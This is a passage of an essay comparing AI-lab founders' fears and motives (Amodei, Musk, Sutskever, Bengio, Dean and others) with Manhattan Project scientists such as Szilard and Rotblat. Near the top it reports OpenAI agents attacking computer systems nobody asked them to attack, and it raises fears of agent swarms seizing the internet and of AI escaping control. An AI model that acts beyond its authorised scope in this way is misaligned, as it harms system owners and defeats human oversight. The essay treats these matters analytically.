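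Lichtenberg's figures also show that the seven founders own nearly equal stakes, about 1.4% each. Amodei, as chief executive and the best known of them, could presumably have taken more. An eighth person, Benjamin Mann, has been at the company from the start, and people often call him a co-founder, but he isn't in the group that controls the special share.

None of this settles what the founders wanted in 2021. Success would have made any founder rich, greedy or not, and nobody could then have counted on the company being worth over a trillion dollars. The pledge and the equal division are evidence against money as the main motive, but much weaker evidence against a wish for control, since a founder could give away 98% of his shares and keep his say over the special share. The wealth matters more for the founders' future decisions. Brockman admitted that the prospect of becoming a billionaire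 had influenced him, and seven people with $20 billion each in a single company would need unusual detachment to judge impartially whether that company should stop.

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but, judging by the timing, comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic could defend the timing by citing its commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion, though by the same count it already had $131 billion in hand. The Anthropic of 2026 would be hard to describe as three-quarters a public good, by the measure in the 2020 memo.

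### Speeding up while asking to slow down

In 2023, Amodei estimated a 10–25% chance of catastrophe. In a September 2026 essay, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a November essay, he wrote that the right choices could make AI's risks "very small".

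His 2023 range covers the danger to the world from everyone's AI combined. The case for Anthropic depends on how much the company's existence changes that total, and some critics think it has raised it. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a forum comment, says it does "at least a little", though not that much. The commenter argues that even a rival that cares nothing about extinction has ordinary reasons to delay a faulty product, but that another serious competitor makes that rival more willing to cut corners.

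The disagreement has sharpened now that AI does part of the work of building AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company asked laboratories, including its own, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their successors. In November Amodei went further and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. He had also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could discuss safety, and he said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his proposed rules voluntarily.

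Anthropic gives investors a different account in its filing. According to Mowshowitz, the company plays down the danger there, mentions existential risk only briefly, and makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan, warning that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic intends to race until a rule binds everyone and then obey that rule. Mowshowitz notes that embedded evaluators are the only step in Amodei's September plan that Anthropic will take whether or not other companies do.

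## Who else founded laboratories, and who stayed out

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic alone aren't enough evidence that fear of AI leads people to build it, because they were chosen for having worried founders. A fair test also needs to include worried people who never founded a laboratory and founders who weren't worried.

The pattern could be partly a coincidence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites recent surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Suppose 40% of the people able to start a frontier laboratory share that view, and worry has no effect on who founds one. If each laboratory has three founders who form their opinions independently, the chance that a laboratory has at least one worried founder is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, and the chance that three laboratories all do is about 48%.

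But in 2011 Shane Legg complained that too few people knew about the risk. If only 5% of potential founders were worried then, the chance that one laboratory would have a worried founder falls to 14%, and the chance that all three would falls to about 0.3%. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation for DeepMind and OpenAI, but a worried founder in 2023 or later is much less surprising.

### Musk starts again

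Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. The filing named him as the company's sole director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. He then signed an open letter, dated 22 March, that asked laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter said that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", as Fortune (2023) quotes it. When the filing surfaced, eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* pointed out how awkward it was that he had registered the company before signing the letter.

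Musk announced xAI on 12 July and discussed it in a live Twitter session two days later. He said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. DailyAI's *Musk’s mission for xAI* quotes him as saying that xAI would instead build an AI "in a good way, sort of hopefully".

It is hard to infer much about his motives from his signature, because a ban on training models beyond GPT-4 would barely have affected a company that had no model, and it would have given xAI six months to hire people and buy chips while its rivals waited. He may still have sincerely wanted the pause, since fearing AI and wanting to catch up with OpenAI were both reasons to sign.

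Musk planned to make AI safe by making it "maximally curious". According to *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, which reproduces the company's summary of the session, he reasoned that a superintelligence that wants the truth will find a universe with humanity in it more interesting than one without. This might give such a system a reason to keep some people alive, but not to treat them well, since biologists find mice interesting and still experiment on them. Musk also said that competition keeps companies honest. Kyle Kosic, one of his first employees, went further and extended the old fear of Google to include OpenAI. He told the same session that the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities", according to McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*.

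In July 2026 Musk told the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's grip on AI, but that this had ended up speeding up the race, partly because Anthropic then split from OpenAI. He has not drawn the same conclusion about xAI, the second competitor he founded. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) also reports his proposal that leading laboratories should have a week or two to examine each other's models before release.

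A month later, Musk reportedly told staff at the coding company Cursor that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before anyone else (Landymore, 2026, *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*). SpaceX, his rocket company, had by then absorbed xAI and had just bought Cursor for $60 billion. Landymore objects that if nobody can control AI, it makes no difference who builds it first. In that case, Musk's r_s would equal r_o in the earlier arithmetic, and his entry could not reduce the risk but could increase it by speeding up development.

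The remark would be coherent if an AI that has escaped control might keep the character its makers gave it, as the theory of the curious machine seems to assume. In that case everything depends on how well xAI shapes character, and its record is poor. Its chatbot, Grok, has called itself an incarnation of Adolf Hitler. Landymore is openly hostile to Musk, but notices that Musk didn't argue that his company was the only one people could trust. Someone who greatly overrated his own care would be unlikely to say "sort of hopefully." Musk's conduct at xAI looks more like a wish for control, or a wish not to be left out.

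### A company with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after its board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. He had made his worry public by signing the 2023 statement on extinction. The company announced one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and Sutskever told Bloomberg that it would "not do anything else up until then".

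The promise was meant to avoid the pressures that had changed OpenAI. A laboratory with no customers has no launch dates to meet or sales to protect, and it doesn't startle its rivals the way ChatGPT startled Google. SSI called this scaling in peace. But SSI also gave up most of the ways a careful laboratory could make others safer, since rivals can't copy safety methods they haven't seen. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, notes that SSI published no research in its first two years and that its website held little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs.

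SSI could therefore reduce the danger only by building the decisive system itself. If it had a 10% chance of doing so, and its system would be 10 percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe than the one built otherwise, its existence would lower the overall risk by 1 percentage point. Any acceleration it caused would reduce that benefit. SSI's silence keeps the acceleration small, though the company still competes for researchers, chips and money.

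SSI raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, with no revenue. Gross left for Meta that summer. In July 2026, when SSI still had no product, the chip maker Nvidia took a substantial stake in it. SSI said the investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

The promise had already begun to weaken in November 2025, when Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might change its plan, because superintelligence could take a long time and because he saw value in people seeing powerful AI out in the world. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of SSI's backers, said he had just been given access to a new model that would be the year's most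 important release, though he didn't name it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion in total and might launch a model soon.

The promise held for more than two years, longer than many people would have guessed for a company that had raised so much money from investors. Releasing a model that falls short of superintelligence would break it. Sutskever's second reason for changing course is reasonable, since the public may need to see such systems before it takes them seriously. But OpenAI gave the same reason for releasing its models early, and investors would welcome it whether or not it was true.

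### Those who refused

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to create a superhuman AI as soon as possible. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he decided this was wrong, because a machine can be extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. The institute turned to the mathematics of making AI safe. Two decades later its leaders judged that this work had failed to keep up with progress in AI, and they now spend most of their effort persuading governments to stop the development of superhuman AI.

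Yudkowsky didn't sign the March 2023 letter because, he wrote in *Time*, it was "asking for too little". He expected that if anyone, including himself or his friends, built a superhuman AI under present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He stays out because he thinks nobody knows how to build one safely, so even a careful team would fail.

MIRI never had the money or the engineers to compete, so Yudkowsky arguably stayed out of a race he had no chance of winning, though he had also spent years turning down the easier option of joining someone else's laboratory. Staying out didn't keep him from speeding up AI development. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind find money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing, but DeepMind's founders did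 meet Peter Thiel through MIRI's circle.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies all these systems, had worked at Google since it bought his small company in 2013. For most of that time he thought human-level AI was decades away. He changed his mind in early 2023 and resigned that spring, aged 75. He wrote that he left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and said his age was another reason. He told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have.

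Founders use that same sentence as a reason to start a laboratory, whereas Hinton used it after he had done his work and called it an excuse. His case is still a weak test, because by the time he was frightened he was past the usual age for starting a company and had already made his contribution.

In December 2026 he was also among the individual investors in Discovery Loop, a new laboratory whose first aim is to automate machine-learning research, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*. He may have put in very little. But many worried people expect humans to lose control through automated AI research, and it is odd that the person best known for regretting his work in the field is helping to pay for it.

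Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. In May 2023 he recommended more safety research and a ban, for now, on AIs that pursue goals in the real world, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported. Two years later he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that started with about $30 million, to build AI that such a ban would allow.

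Bengio and his co-authors set out the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They separate intelligence from agency, meaning the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals. Their "Scientist AI" is meant to have no goals. One part generates theories to explain the data it receives, and another uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. To stop it from steering events through its forecasts, its developers can ask it to predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist. It could also check the actions proposed by other companies' agents. It would estimate the probability of various harms, and an action would go ahead only if those probabilities were low enough.

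They reject the usual path because of the precautionary principle. When a harm would be extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown, they argue, developers should evaluate the risk before taking it and avoid "experimenting or innovating in potentially catastrophic ways." Amodei is similarly uncertain but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he thinks AI development will continue without him.

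LawZero is a borderline case of entry. One of the uses Bengio and his colleagues foresee for their system is helping people build superintelligence more safely, and if it guarded well against dangerous agents, companies could become more willing to run them. They also call the system "trustworthy and safe by design", a phrase a laboratory's founder would use. If agency emerged in it anyway, they would have built the thing they warned about, and they devote a good part of the paper to preventing that. Still, Bengio gave up a commercial opportunity, since a system that can't act is worth much less to customers than an agent, and a scientist of his standing could surely have raised billions of dollars to build agents.

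### Founders who weren't afraid

LeCun thinks the fear is mistaken. He was the only one of the three prizewinners who didn't sign the extinction statement, and in June 2023 he told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". He doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and understand little about the physical world. He said engineers would notice a dangerous design in time, and "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it". The founders of the three main laboratories are evidence against this, because they worried that AI could be catastrophic and built it anyway. LeCun led AI research at Meta, Facebook's parent company, for years and then founded AMI Labs to build systems that learn how the world works. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026.

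Mark Zuckerberg had reached a similar view of the pessimists by 2017, when he called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible". In 2025 he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised a personal superintelligence for everybody, though his announcement conceded that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. He put Alexandr Wang in charge of the laboratory. A few months earlier, Wang had co-written a paper on superintelligence as a threat to national security. A company's leaders can disagree about the danger or change their minds, so "unworried" fits Zuckerberg's stated view better than Meta as a whole.

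Arthur Mensch left DeepMind and founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with two researchers from Meta. They wanted to build European models that developers could download. A year later Mensch told *The New York Times* that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that he was an atheist. He said this while his company was lobbying against strict European rules, and his view before he founded it is harder to establish.

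The record on Chinese founders is even thinner. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, has given few interviews. In them he attributed the company mainly to curiosity about what AI can do and a wish to see China originate technology instead of copying it. He has said almost nothing in public about extinction. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, which shows some willingness to discuss severe risks but not what its founders feared when they began. Public silence is weak evidence that Chinese founders are unworried, since they have less to gain from alarming people and perhaps more to lose.

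Jeff Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, is the most recent case. Dean had been at Google for 27 years and was its chief scientist when he left in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, three of its most accomplished engineers and researchers. Google's chief executive reportedly met them several times to try to talk them out of leaving, and then invested. By December Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion and employed 43 people.

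Discovery Loop builds AI agents that propose an experiment, run it, study the result and try again, thousands at a time. It plans to use them first to improve its own machine learning, then to work on medicine and solar energy. *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业* (刘, 2026) reports that Le admitted in an interview that models are still bad at proposing truly new ideas, so people will supply some of them at first. The company aims to automate more of the cycle in the long term.

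Anthropic has asked the industry to prepare to slow down AI that improves AI. Discovery Loop's mission statement promises a "deeply positive, empowering force for humanity" and doesn't mention catastrophe. Dean's reasons for leaving were ordinary. A small company can concentrate on one thing, and a well-funded team can now rent computing power that only giants like Google used to have. He also told *The New York Times*, in remarks quoted by Axios, that the new company might make decisions that weren't in its purest financial interests. Dean would have had the same reasons to found the company even if every other laboratory were perfectly safe.

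### Fear and self-trust compared

| Person | View on record beforehand | Choice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Had warned for years that AI might kill everyone | Founded xAI, 2023 | A pause was unrealistic, so he would try to build a good AI |
| Ilya Sutskever | Signed the 2023 extinction statement | Founded SSI, 2024 | To build superintelligence safely, away from commercial pressure |
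| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Came to expect that superhuman AI would kill everyone | Gave up building; campaigns for a halt | Nobody knows how to do it safely |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Decided in 2023 that the danger was near | Left Google and founded nothing; later invested in Discovery Loop | To speak freely, and his age |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed the pause letter and the extinction statement | Founded LawZero, 2025, to build AI without agency | Precaution against a severe harm of unknown likelihood |
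| Yann LeCun | Called fears of a takeover "preposterously ridiculous" | Founded AMI Labs | Language models won't reach human-level intelligence |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Called doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" | Set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025 | Personal superintelligence for everybody |
| Arthur Mensch | Unclear; dismissed AGI a year after founding | Founded Mistral, 2023 | European models that anyone can download |
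| Liang Wenfeng | Almost nothing on extinction | Founded DeepSeek, 2023 | Curiosity, and original Chinese research |
| Jeff Dean | Little on extinction | Founded Discovery Loop, 2026 | Focus, and faster science |

Concern about catastrophe isn't necessary for founding a laboratory, since LeCun founded one without it. It isn't sufficient either, because Yudkowsky and Bengio were as worried as any founder and declined. The table can't show whether concern makes founding a laboratory more likely, because it leaves out the many thousands of capable researchers who weren't worried and founded nothing.

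Among people worried about AI catastrophe, the level of fear doesn't predict well who founded a laboratory. Hinton has put the chance of AI taking over at 10–20%, which is close to Musk's and Amodei's estimates, but Musk and Amodei founded laboratories after they became worried and Hinton didn't. Only Yudkowsky, who is close to certain of disaster, has a clearly different estimate. Someone who expects disaster whoever builds the system sees no gap between r_s and r_o to act on, so extreme fear can stop a person from founding a laboratory when moderate fear might lead them to do it.

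Trust in one's own ability to build advanced AI safely better explains who founded a laboratory. Sutskever and Bengio are the closest comparison. Both pioneered the same methods and signed the extinction statement, and they founded research organisations within about a year of each other. Sutskever thought a small team of his own could build a superintelligence and make it safe. Bengio thought nobody should build a superintelligent agent until someone had found out how to control it, and he wasn't willing to assume he would be that person. General self-confidence explains little. Yudkowsky has always trusted his own judgement, but he believes everyone will fail to build it safely.

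This explanation has two problems. Musk doesn't fit it, since he founded a laboratory while sounding unsure that it would turn out well. It is also partly circular, because we mostly infer how far people trust their own care from whether they founded a laboratory or refused to. Founders' stated confidence is weak evidence, since they have to sound confident when asking investors for billions.

Yudkowsky's case partly helps with this problem, because he changed his mind. He set out to build a superintelligence when he trusted that it would turn out well, and stopped when he no longer did. But his fear grew at the same time and for the same reason, so even his case can't fully separate the effect of fear from the effect of trust.

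## The Manhattan Project scientists

Demis Hassabis partly modelled his early plan for a safe AI project on Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. Los Alamos was part of the Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran from 1942. Many of the project's scientists dreaded the weapon, but said they were building it mainly because Germany might do so first. Germany was out of the race before they finished. It is hard to find a case in the history of the AI laboratories where a feared rival so clearly dropped out.

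### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, began thinking in 1933 about how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He realised that if a nucleus gave off two particles whenever one struck it, this could start a chain reaction of enormous power. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, then suggested in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

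Szilard still kept looking for an element that would sustain the reaction. He wanted to restrict who learned about it, but he also wanted to find it, so he did not wait for a rival to force him into a dangerous field.

Szilard was in New York in January 1939 when he heard that researchers in Europe had discovered uranium fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

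By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Fermi disliked secrecy on principle but accepted the majority's view and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts but went along with the plan. The plan still needed Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, who had already reported that fission releases neutrons and were now working out how many. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled them the proposal. They called it "very reasonable" but too late, and about a week later Joliot decided to publish.

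The French thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. They believed in open science, needed money for research on nuclear power, and could hardly imagine that everyone would keep such an unusual pact. They also assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on the same question, though Weart writes that only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. The replaceability premise was true in one sense, because Columbia discovered the neutrons at almost the same time. But Columbia was willing to keep quiet, so the French were wrong to think someone else would soon publish anyway.

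Joliot and his colleagues in Paris didn't trust others to stay silent, so they published their paper on 22 April 1939. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments, and both countries soon had official research programmes. The paper therefore helped start the German programme that later frightened the Manhattan Project's scientists.

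### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard now tried to get the American government involved. He worked with Albert Einstein on a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. Einstein wrote that a single bomb exploded in a port "might very well destroy the whole port", though he considered such bombs much less certain than the chain reaction (letter reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The outbreak of war delayed the letter, and Alexander Sachs, an economist who had advised Roosevelt, delivered it on 11 October.

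Historians disagree about how much the letter achieved. The US National Archives credits the *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* (1939) with launching what became the Manhattan Project. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises research by Katja Grace, who studied Szilard as an example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology. She found that the letter led to a government committee on uranium, but that this committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration. Weart describes the committee as almost inactive. At one of its rare meetings, in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists arrange any censorship they wanted themselves.

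Szilard held back one of his own papers on fission and persuaded other physicists to do the same. Fermi was angry at first, but he eventually withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on heavy water, which was much rarer and which they never had enough of. By the summer of 1940, a committee of physicists was screening all American fission papers before publication. Szilard's push for secrecy may have done more to prevent a German bomb than the letter he helped write to Roosevelt. Grace concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project, though it also fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

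### After the German danger passed

Joseph Rotblat thought of the bomb in February 1939, as a physicist in Poland, and tried to put it out of his mind because he believed that scientists shouldn't make weapons. He started work on it in Liverpool after Germany invaded Poland. He explained in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he believed Hitler wouldn't dare use an atomic bomb against an enemy who could retaliate with one. He was building it "in order that it should not be used". His reasoning is very close to the concern explanation, and it depended entirely on the possibility of a German bomb.

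Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944. When he saw how much effort the bomb required even with American resources, he doubted that Germany could match it, but he stayed in case the Germans had found a shortcut. In March he heard General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. That November, American intelligence officers in Strasbourg found German physicists' papers showing that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Around the end of the year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up long before, and he asked to leave.

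Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that they had invented most of it. The intelligence chief conceded this but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his colleagues couldn't debate his reasons or follow his example. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's obituary of him, *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

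Many others had joined because of Germany, and Rotblat wondered why they stayed. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, he says the most common reason they gave was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that speaking up would damage their careers. Rotblat thought that these people, who all had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let somebody else decide.

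Rotblat was recalling conversations from forty years earlier, and his account makes him look better than anyone else in it. But he also wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose. Testimony from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, supports Rotblat's account. Oppenheimer told the 1954 hearing that ended his security clearance, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." He said people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success, as had happened with the atomic bomb. He was explaining why he had dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb once a promising design appeared, so he had reason to make his change of mind sound natural. But although he and Rotblat disagreed about a great deal, both gave curiosity as a reason for carrying on.

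Japan replaced Germany as a target. According to CERN Courier, people at Los Alamos knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb, but few questioned whether to continue. If concern about a German bomb had been the main motive for most of the scientists, many more would probably have left or at least asked to slow down.

The scientists who stayed had some good excuses. Not everyone knew what Rotblat knew, or believed it. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) says that scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. For them the original reason lasted until May 1945, when the bomb was nearly ready. The war with Japan was also killing people every day, so anyone who thought the bomb would end it had a humane reason to finish. And no scientist could stop the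 project by resigning. These excuses make it harder to accuse any one person of bad faith, but hardly anyone seems to have reconsidered the work when the original reason for it was gone.

### Steering from inside

Scientists who stayed could try to influence how the government used the bomb. Most of the attempts came from Chicago, where people had largely finished their part of the work and had time to think. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces the first attempt to a briefing on 2 June 1945, when Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, told the staff what the government's advisers were considering. Nine days later, a committee led by the physicist James Franck, with Szilard as a member, had finished a report.

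Franck and colleagues proposed that America show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before any military use. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would shock other countries and make it very hard to convince them that America sincerely wanted to ban such weapons. For readers who thought a ban was hopeless, they added that a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", so America should delay that demonstration as long as possible and use the time to extend its lead. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

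The Franck Report acknowledged that it would look strange for the scientists who had started the project to resist using the bomb. It explained that the "compelling reason" for building it so fast had been fear of Germany. A military censor inked out the report's next sentence.

Franck took the report to Washington. The committee advising President Harry Truman on the bomb had a scientific panel of Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. The panel replied, as quoted by JF Ptak Science Books (2008), that it could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. On 21 June, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, the committee reaffirmed its decision to use the bomb. The four scientists with the most influence had supported what the government already intended. They may have been right about the demonstration,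 since nobody knew how Japan would react to one. But people who hope to restrain a project from inside tend to assume that influential insiders will share their views, and these four did not share Franck's.

Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. He sent an early version of his petition to colleagues at other sites with a cover letter (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), in which he pointed out that people condemned Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis' immoral acts. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first bomb test. In it, Szilard and 69 others wrote that the danger of an atomic attack on America had passed with Germany's defeat. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms he would impose on Japan and Japan had refused them.

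According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it through Groves's deputy to Groves, who kept it until August. An assistant to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. Groves had meanwhile been looking for evidence against Szilard, and on 4 July he wrote to Szilard's former employer in Oxford to ask about a meeting (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two later lists in the same file that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when many of them left the project. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, which is plausible but not certain.

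Compton also asked Farrington Daniels, the Chicago laboratory's director, to poll the scientists. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported the votes for five options that July.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a quick surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
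| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb in public but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

About 250 scientists were eligible, and 150 voted. Either side of the argument could cite the result as support. The first three options, which allowed full military use in the end, received 87% of the votes, while the second, third and fourth, which put some kind of demonstration first, received 83%. The most popular option was the vaguest, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean striking a remote base or destroying a city.

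American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. None of these efforts visibly affected the decision to bomb the cities. After the war, the scientists helped win civilian control of atomic energy in the United States, but the attempt at international control failed. Their bargaining power had been greatest at the beginning, when the Army needed them to build a bomb, but they had joined without setting conditions on its use. Hassabis did set conditions when he sold DeepMind to Google, but those conditions eroded.

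### Whether the air would burn

The scientists also had to consider whether their first test might destroy the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, Edward Teller raised the fear that the heat of a bomb might start a fusion reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to Michigan and tell Compton in person, a trip recounted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. The article also quotes a 1982 interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe said he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute". Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

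Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin analyzed the problem more thoroughly in a 1946 report, which the Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. A reaction spreads only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. In air the main fuel would be nitrogen, whose nuclei can fuse when they collide at extreme temperatures. But hot nuclei also pass energy to the electrons around them, which radiate it away. Because air is transparent, most of that radiation escapes instead of keeping the reaction hot.

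The three physicists compared the gains with the losses over a range of temperatures. Where they were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they came into contact, which was far more often than they expected. Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. In their abstract, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, they named one "disquieting feature", which was that the ratio of losses to gains fell as the temperature rose, to a low of about 1.6. They added, in lines quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that only bombs much larger than any under consideration could reach such temperatures, and that another form of energy loss would then add to the margin of safety.

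They were less confident at the end of the report, where they wrote that the argument's complexity and its lack of a satisfactory experimental basis made further work "highly desirable". They finished the report a year after the first test, and the historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that it isn't clear they had used exactly the same logic before the test. Teller and Konopinski apparently wrote a report in 1943, but Wellerstein has seen only references to it. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because they were then extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein suspects Teller of overstating the earlier uncertainty to make his new project, the hydrogen bomb, seem safe by comparison.

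Nobody calculated a probability, although Compton later seemed to give one. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examines a published interview in which Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent could find no basis for such a figure in the 1946 report. Bethe told him, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

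The figure is still interesting as a view of what risk was acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. The people who judged the danger at Los Alamos also wanted to run the test. Kent thinks scientists shouldn't decide what risk is acceptable according to their own tastes. He wants people to agree on that before a dangerous experiment, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in the experiment.

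They judged this danger correctly. In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. But one sound calculation doesn't show that their models were reliable in general. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) cites Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test for which Los Alamos had left an important reaction out of its forecast. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as expected, and its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

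### The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin

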